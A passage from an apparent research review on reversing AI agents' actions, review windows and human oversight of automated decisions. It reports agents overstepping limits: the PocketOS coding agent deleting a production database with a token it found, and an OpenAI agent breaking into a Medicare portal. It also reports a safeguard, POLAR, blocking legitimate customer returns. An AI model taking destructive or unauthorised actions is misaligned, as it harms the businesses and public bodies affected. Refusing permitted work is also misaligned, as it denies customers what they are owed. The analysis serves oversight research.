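Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures work. In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some runs a colleague edited it afterward. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit on four variants of the file, which differed in character set and line endings. The results were the same for all four.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if the file hasn't changed since | Three-way merge |
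|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work | Stops and keeps the colleague's work |

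Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had done any. A three-way merge compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, just after it, and now, so the program can remove the agent's change and keep the colleague's. When the two changes overlap, the program stops and leaves the decision to a person, with the agent's mistake still in the file.

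The saved copy did bring back the exact starting state, so a test that checked only for this would have counted all eight cases as successes. But without the agent's mistake the company would still have had the colleague's paragraph, so erasing it isn't restoration. (The choice of baseline for relative reachability raised the same issue.)

A merge can also keep too much. If the colleague saw the wrong date in the schedule and added a paragraph about parking on Thursday, the merge would correct the date but keep the paragraph. The program compares text, so it can't detect that one passage depends on another.

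The longer a review window lasts, the more later work an undo can destroy. In an invented example, suppose colleagues edit the schedule at random times, once every five days on average, and one edit in ten overlaps with the agent's changes.

| Days until the undo | Chance that restoring the saved copy erases later work | Chance that a merge needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 4% |
| 7 | 75% | 13% |
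| 30 | 99.8% | 45% |

In the earlier illustration with a halving time, the chance of restoring anything fell each day. Here the saved copy is as good on day 30 as on day 2, but restoring it would erase an average of six later edits. Keeping backups longer doesn't prevent that loss. A company that offers a 30-day window on a shared file needs a way to remove one change at a time, and someone to settle the conflicts.

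The experiment used short invented files and edits made one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery. The results therefore show how an undo can fail but not how often it does in practice.

### Undoing the wrong change

Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. To undo an agent's commit, they used a command that moves the history back by one commit. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When someone else had added a commit since, the command removed that person's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the person's file was still on disk. A check that blocked the undo unless the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this error.

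The same command failed in another way when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge had been in progress. The test therefore found an exception to the commit tool's draft label, R1.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the other person's row. Another tool made its updates permanent before reporting back to the agent, so the database's rollback command could no longer undo them. Waghmare and Sufi had saved the old values and could write them back, even after someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the reversal left the newer value alone. The tool's draft label, R4, understated how reversible an update is when the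 old values have been saved.

The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations, each with two sample texts, and a full repeat gave identical results.

The last experiment tested closing a browser tab that contained an unsaved draft. Reopening the tab restored the text of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers. If the page saved each keystroke on the user's computer, the text came back in all three. In Chromium and Firefox, plain text boxes came back empty after a browser restart, so how long the draft can be recovered may depend on when the user restarts the browser. The tool's name, "close", does not indicate whether the draft can be recovered.

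### Rewinding an agent's own work

Undoing is simpler when only the agent is making changes. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's working folder and context (the text it has to work from) each time the agent makes a decision. A stuck agent can pick an earlier checkpoint and restart from it, with a note on what went wrong.

One test of rewinding used 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8 percent with it. A second test continued each of 50 failed runs twice from the same point, once with rewinding and once without. Rewinding rescued 30 percent of the runs, compared with 8 percent without it.

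In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files that it had to preserve. An agent without rewinding recreated the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from scratch recovered the files but lost the repairs. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point just before the damage, which recovered the files and kept the repairs.

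Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the context but not the folder, the success rate was 43.9 percent, well below the rate without any rewinding, presumably because the agent's context no longer matched the files. Rewinding the folder but not the context gave 65.9 percent, slightly better than no rewinding but far short of the full method. A company that restores its schedule but not its booking database could have a similar problem, with staff and customers relying on different dates.

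AgentRewind can't reverse network requests or calls to outside services, so it would not have restored a database on a hosting company's servers, such as the one an agent deleted at the software company PocketOS. Nobody else had a reason to edit the folder during the test runs, so the tests don't show whether a rewind would preserve a colleague's work.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. The system treats each attempted repair as a transaction and keeps a list of the actions taken. If the attempt leaves the service worse than before, an undo agent rolls those actions back. On two sets of benchmark problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, but the comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of undo. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review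 of the field, reports that the evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

Both systems also get a quick signal that something is wrong, from a failed requirement or a measure of the service's health, so the undo can come before much else has happened. A course scheduled for the wrong day would trigger neither signal, and the company might not hear of it until a participant complained.

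### When the user changes their mind

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what an agent should do when the user changes the instructions halfway through a task. It sorts actions into four types. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible actions have neither. These types are close to the five classes above, but they don't include a separate class for recovery that needs outside help.

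They also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

ratio = number of idempotent or reversible tools ÷ number of all tools available

An agent with twelve tools, nine of which only read or make reversible changes, has a ratio of 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that we should expect at least a quarter of this agent's actions to cause some unavoidable loss if the user's new instructions conflict with them. That inference holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one email tool and eleven tools for reading files has a ratio of 0.92, even if all it does is send emails.

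The method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, compensates where possible, and continues from there. The tests used simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, in which the new instructions always contradicted something the agent had already done. There were 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

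| Response to the new instructions | Average quality | Earlier steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Follow them without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undo from the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |

Undoing from the first conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and threw away 14.6 times fewer steps. But it used more tokens (pieces of words), about 137,000 per run compared with 117,000 for starting again.

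The results for cancellations are the most relevant to review windows, because a user who withdraws a request is much like a reviewer who reverses a decision. An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored 4.94. Starting again scored 3.46, undoing from the first conflict scored 2.94, and carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.80. Most of the benefit of a cancellation therefore came from hearing about it before acting. The tools were simulated, so even the 2.94 doesn't account for any difficulty in cancelling with a real airline or caterer.

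### Searching for a way back before acting

An agent could also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) applied automated planning to undoing mistakes by cloud administrators, who can delete a disk with a few wrong commands. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, does a similar search before each change that a language-model agent proposes.

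POLAR relies on a handwritten catalog of which actions undo which others. Each entry gives an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under some condition, or a compensating action with a known loss, or marks the action as irreversible. The program builds an undo sequence by working backward through the proposed actions and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a single irreversible action brings it to zero. POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence.

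Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. In the shop, however, the average reward for one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that POLAR blocked most often there included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may have been entitled to request.

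The search may not have caused the gains. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, and the airline catalog had none, so the program refused nearly every change. That variant gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. Refusing most changes may therefore help a weak agent as much as the search does. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so the tests can't show whether they work. There was also no independent record of which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have done harm.

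### Effects outside the system

Few researchers have built a way to undo an agent's effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, and only 27 included any kind of rollback. Those 27 include methods for restoring the agent's own stored information and compensating for a half-finished task, so methods for undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, are rarer still. Many of the 435 works had no reason to deal with undo, so the share doesn't measure how often an undo fails, but it suggests that a company would find few tested methods to choose from.

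Restoring an agent can also create new effects. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that goes back to a checkpoint from before it made a payment. Because the agent has no record of the payment, it requests it again in slightly different words, and the payment service treats this as a new request and pays twice. To prevent this, the system needs a record of irreversible actions that survives the rollback. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes more generally that guarantees about outside effects depend on specific mechanisms, such as a stable identity for each request, and cover only the calls that go through those mechanisms.

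A clear display can at least keep reviewers from assuming that every step can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback screen that shows in advance which steps the system can restore and which it can't. In the training company's case, a reviewer would see that the file and the database can be restored but that the email needs a correction.

### Why deleting a message doesn't undo a disclosure

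Deleting a message doesn't remove what readers remember or the copies and screenshots they have made. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their rules let a company move other actions to a lower class if it documents a reason, such as a reliable backup, but don't allow this for disclosures.

Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, list a sent email as compensable, with a correction as the remedy. The two classifications seem to be based on different harms. If the email gives the wrong day, a correction that arrives before anyone has changed their plans may undo most of the harm. If the agent also attached a list of the participants' health problems, a correction is useless because the list is accurate.

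A password leak can be partly undone. The recipients will still know the password, but the company can change it so that it no longer works. A one-hour review window might be enough if nobody uses the password in that hour. Reviewing the list of health problems helps only before the email is sent, or at least before anyone opens it, and the sender often can't check whether anyone has.

Some actions disclose information as a side effect. If the booking database emails participants whenever a date changes, the agent's update also sends a message to twelve people. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change with an incidental notification by whether the change itself can be undone, and they acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Their rule would probably make the training company's update look safer than it is.

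An agent can disclose data just by requesting a web page, because the address can contain that data. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required a person's approval. One rule required approval whenever an agent that had already read data was about to contact an unapproved destination. It would have paused all 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, while a rule that required approval only when the agent was about to change something would have paused 18. The first rule caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible disclosures.

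The stricter rule added only nine pauses across 1,209 harmless runs, bringing the total to 1,904, or about 1.6 per run. The replay counted pauses but didn't test whether a person who had approved hundreds of harmless requests would notice the harmful one.

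## Studies of people reviewing automated decisions

Pausing an action for human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. That depends partly on how long the reviewer has before the action can no longer be undone, and partly on how much of that time they spend on the case. The reviewer also needs information that can expose the error and the authority to reverse the decision, but a review window guarantees only that time is available.

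### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic check participants had to run. In two others the code failed the check, and in the last two it was correct. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality. Once the code passed, participants decided for themselves when to move on.

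They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, for example by rerunning a supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. But a targeted check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

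Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference is probably time spent on the repair after finding the defect, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have led to a fix in the other tasks. More time also won't help someone who keeps rerunning the same example, because they won't find the refund error that way even in an hour.

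The 39 percent is specific to these defects, since the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The rate also varied with skill, as beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people were in the second group. If it holds up, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a system that is usually right, because most of the cases they see will be correct.

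### Sending reviewers fewer cases

An organization can give its reviewers more time per case by sending them only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how many cases that would leave for review. They had 16 agent systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold would go through without review, and a clinician would review the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half.

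GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Reviewers had to check 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's to show statistically that the agent and reviewer together were at least 76 percent reliable. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. The same staff would have about a third more time to review each Sonnet 5 case.

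No clinicians took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of the referred cases right. They calculated that the arrangement would miss the target if that figure fell below 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 or 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5. At 75 percent, only Sonnet 5's arrangement would meet the target. Referred cases may be harder than average, which would lower reviewers' accuracy.

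Some errors would never reach a reviewer. Based on the reported figures, about 11 percent of all Sonnet 5's answers would be wrong and go unreviewed, compared with about 13 percent of GPT-5.4's. A longer review window would not help correct these errors unless someone else reported them.

### Four minutes for a debt case

The best recent evidence on a public and financial decision comes from debt collection in Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask to win by default judgment. Court staff check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements. Their job is much like reviewing automated decisions, though the requests aren't automated decisions, because they have to find errors in a file that looks complete and that nobody is contesting.

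*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case. The files average about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds audited, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment.

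The researchers then trained 66 law students and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. One group worked alone. The other used an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the file.

| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases reviewed | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 11 | 73% | 82% |
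| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Corrected papers first | 44 | 86% | 89% |

Students working alone did far better than the court had. They had more than twice as long, but they also had an explicit checklist and knew they were in a study. Worledge and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

The comparison between the two groups of students is more informative because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random. Students with the assistant judged the average requirement correctly about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time. Better information therefore improved the review even though students spent less time on it. However, there were few serious defects, and the students sometimes followed the assistant when it was wrong, though they caught most of its mistakes.

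Reviewers can also be too suspicious. Students working alone rejected 18 percent of the cases that had no defect serious enough for rejection, compared with 9 percent for students with the assistant. Counting only the errors that reviewers catch misses the correct decisions they overturn.

One detail of the experiment resembles a hold that expires. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied.

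The earlier calculation of when to hold 10,000 decisions used an invented catch rate of 60 percent, which made holding worth $60 per decision. Holding is worth $39 per decision at the coding study's rate of 39 percent, and $73 at the unaided students' rate of 73 percent for the most serious defects. Neither rate necessarily applies to other kinds of decision.

### Why a longer window doesn't add attention

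*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit on review as a simple inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of cases that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each case needs, and C is the total reviewer time available in that period. If V × L is greater than C, either some cases get no review or each gets less than it needs.

A longer review window doesn't give reviewers more time for each dispute. Suppose a team receives 100 disputes a day and has 1,000 minutes of reviewer time a day, or ten minutes per dispute. About 200 disputes can be open at once with a two-day window, and 3,000 with a 30-day window. In both cases, the team has to close 100 disputes a day or the backlog will eventually outgrow any window, so reviewers still have ten minutes for each dispute.

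The Los Angeles court receives as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Reviewing that many would take 2,000 hours at four minutes each, or 5,000 hours at the students' limit of ten minutes. The court could handle the larger workload by hiring people or cutting the number of requests that need full review, but not by moving the deadline. The same arithmetic applies to a credit bureau with 30 days for each dispute.

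A longer window helps in other ways. The team can catch up after a busy week, and the person affected has more time to send documents. Someone may also notice an error before the window closes, for example when a participant complains that a course is on the wrong day.

Automation can make the shortage worse by raising V. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that training and hiring can't increase reviewer time as fast as AI can increase output. Worledge and colleagues expect a similar problem in court, as debt buyers use AI to file more cases.

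### Green's critique and the field evidence

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, written before AI agents were in wide use, Ben Green (2021) made the general case against relying on human reviewers. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials be free to depart from its advice, and some asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all of them assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, an ability most research had failed to find. People often defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often make the result worse. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

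His second argument is that the policies may lead officials to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on a front-line worker with little power over the system.

Green also objected to review after the fact because the person harmed has to know they can ask for it and have the means to do so, and the harm may be complete before they get an answer. Teddy Broe's case in Michigan closely fits this description.

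*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, supports the point about deference. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of job or loan applicants and chose one person from each pair. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, some got advice from an AI that used both, and some decided alone. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers had warned those advised by the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

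Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway, so inattention may not fully explain the result. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the discriminatory AI was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' own checks.

Results from real workplaces are more favorable to reviewers. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared staff working alone, staff using an algorithm, and the decisions the algorithm would have made alone. It found that staff using the algorithm produced smaller racial, ethnic, gender and socioeconomic disparities in investigations than the algorithm would have produced by itself. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice at a large European savings bank didn't lower the quality of the advice.

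Neither result measures how many errors reviewers caught. Disparities can shrink while many individual decisions are still wrong, and advice can keep its quality if the banker changes almost nothing. Still, both results count against the strongest version of Green's claim, that human judgment adds no protection. The weaker version, that the presence of a reviewer is no evidence that errors will be found, holds up well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

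Most of the evidence on either side has another weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The coding study, for example, used short tasks and planted defects.

### Changes that might improve review

The usual reply to Green is that review fails when it is badly designed, and that it can be designed better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation, that managers keep workloads low enough for reviewers to deliberate, and that someone audit a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the recommendation.

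The first idea has some experimental support. Dissanayake and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that designs that make people think harder about a problem before or while they get AI help can reduce overreliance. An independent first judgment is one such design, but it requires the reviewer to do the task from the beginning. This increases L, and by the inequality above, a larger L means fewer cases.

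The case for lower workloads is weaker. Chatrath and colleagues assumed how accurate reviewers would be rather than measuring it, so they can't show whether reviewers would use extra time well.

Giving reviewers better evidence has the strongest support, from the randomized comparison of law students. Whether the reviewer can find the relevant passage seems to matter, since a complete record may be too long to read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The median error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, long before the symptom appeared, so a person who looks only at the last few steps would probably miss it too.

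Feedback may also help. In the coding study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects before the feedback and 51 percent afterwards. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognized defects more often. Everyone got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to when to ask for a second opinion.

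Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that its planned form of oversight works and then win public approval. For a review window, the agency could get this evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers find at their normal workload.

### Authority to reverse

The participants in the coding study could edit the code themselves, and the law students could reject a request by clicking a button. Their catch rates therefore don't reflect the extra step many real reviewers face of getting the decision changed. An employee who finds an error may need a manager's approval, or may work for a company that can't reverse the decision, as CoreLogic couldn't in the Arroyos' case.

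Formal permission to override the AI may not be enough either. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts a reviewer as having authority only if the reviewer can override the AI without hurting their career under case-completion targets. A reviewer who must close a case every four minutes but needs twenty to document a reversal has a reason to approve even an obvious error.

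## Usage data and incident reports from deployed agents

The authority to reverse an agent's action is useful only while the action can still be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take actions that can't be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents its customers had built. A tool call is a single step in which an agent uses a tool, such as to open a file or send an email. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

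The 0.8 percent is far below the share of tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as irreversible, at least partly because Anthropic counted what agents did rather than what their tools could do. For example, an agent may read fifty files for every email it sends.

### What the 0.8 percent covers

In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 actions. The 0.8 percent isn't a rate of harm, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer and most such emails are presumably correct. If 2 percent of the 8,000 actions were mistakes, as in the earlier invented example, the sample would contain about 160 mistakes that nobody could undo.

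Even if few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If every call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster, so that many coding tasks have none while a customer service agent takes them often.

Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting it themselves. They checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73 percent. Involvement also doesn't necessarily mean that someone approved the action before it took effect.

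Labeling errors distort estimates more for a category as rare as irreversible actions. If Claude mislabeled one call in 200, all in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 0.3 percent or as high as 1.3 percent, compared with the estimate of 0.8 percent. When Sufi reviewed AI-assisted labels for tools, far more moved toward "irreversible" than away from it, which is a weak reason to suspect that the estimate is too low.

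Claude also judged each call separately. It saw the conversation up to that point but not the rest of the agent's work, so it could miss harm caused by several steps together. Whether a deletion is reversible also depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation, such as whether the hosting company keeps a backup.

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results and often restore an earlier version. Customer service, sales, finance and other uses each made up at most a few percent, so the average is a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, an agent that edits files hundreds of times a day also counts for more than one that makes a single payment. The sample may also overstate some risks, because Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest calls were security tests in which nothing real was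 at stake.

The use of coding agents has grown since. In a later report, Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its own coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. These sessions all come from one coding product, so they can't be used to update the 0.8 percent figure, which covers agents of many kinds.

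### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, which is a form of hold-then-act review. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them switched to fully automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

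Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking the agent's every step to watching it and stepping in. It advises against laws that require approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the worry is reasonable because reviewers would have to approve so many harmless requests.

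Interrupting an agent doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, so someone who steps in halfway through a long turn may have a lot to reverse. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught in time. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users' interruption rate may simply reflect that they attempted harder tasks.

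Sometimes the agent itself pauses for human input. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These pauses protect the user only if the agent recognizes that it should ask.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account, reported in the Australian technology publication Information Age, the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held both the live database and the latest backups, and the newest copy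 Crane could recover was three months old.

The agent had found a Railway token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's machine. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains and hadn't known it could delete live data. According to Abdelwahab, the token gave access to everything in the account.

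The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, dates the deletion to 24 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's post announcing the recovery to 27 April.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The agent deletes the database and its backups in nine seconds |
| Within 10 minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
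| More than 30 hours later | Railway still can't say whether recovery is possible |
| 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume from its web dashboard. The agent instead used Railway's API, an interface for programs, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Within days Railway had extended the 48-hour window to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

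The soft delete would very likely have changed the outcome, since Crane noticed the problem within ten minutes and would have had more than 47 hours left to undo the deletion. Without the soft delete, he had to wait while Railway found out whether a copy had survived. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company used. The data was recoverable throughout, but for more than 30 hours nobody could rely on that, so a rental company deciding whether to rebuild its bookings by hand had to assume they were gone.

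Even a 48-hour soft delete can expire before anyone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody tries to open it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the deletion goes unnoticed for 64 hours.

### What the restored database didn't repair

The data apparently all came back, according to Tom's Hardware, but the rental companies had already been working without it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some clients. Thirty hours is probably a minimum, because Railway couldn't yet promise a recovery at that point.

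In the meantime, people rebuilt bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Restoring the database didn't recover the hours they had spent. It may also have created more work, because a database from before the deletion wouldn't include bookings that customers had made or changed since. Someone presumably had to merge the two sets of records.

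### A television series that had to be cut again

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported what sounded like a worse version of the same accident. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start in November. News sites abroad picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

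The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, and that its program director blamed a failed backup. TV4 commissioned the show and has a reputation to protect, but the only evidence against its account comes from anonymous sources. The deletion therefore shouldn't count as an agent incident unless better evidence appears.

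It is still a useful case of failed recovery. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, and the launch moved to 2027. But the original edit was lost. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, put the lost work at hundreds of days. A new cut gives viewers a series to watch, but it doesn't restore the original, and the editors have to repeat much of the work.

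PocketOS recovered its data after its founder thought the recent backups were lost, but the backup for the production of *The Challenge Sverige* didn't work when it was needed. A company can't tell from a settings page whether its data is recoverable, so it has to test the backup by restoring something from it before relying on it.

### A breach that took twelve weeks to report

A review can't begin until someone notices what the agent did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal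 for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. The message went to an address for security tips from the public and remained there for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

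OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and said it should have responded better. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

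A 30-day review window starting on the day of the breach would have closed before OpenAI's first known record of it. A window starting with the email would have given Services Australia time to investigate, but not to undo the disclosure, which had been complete since June. Earlier notice would mainly have helped the agency close the vulnerability. The agency began repairs only in September, so until then the portal was presumably open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

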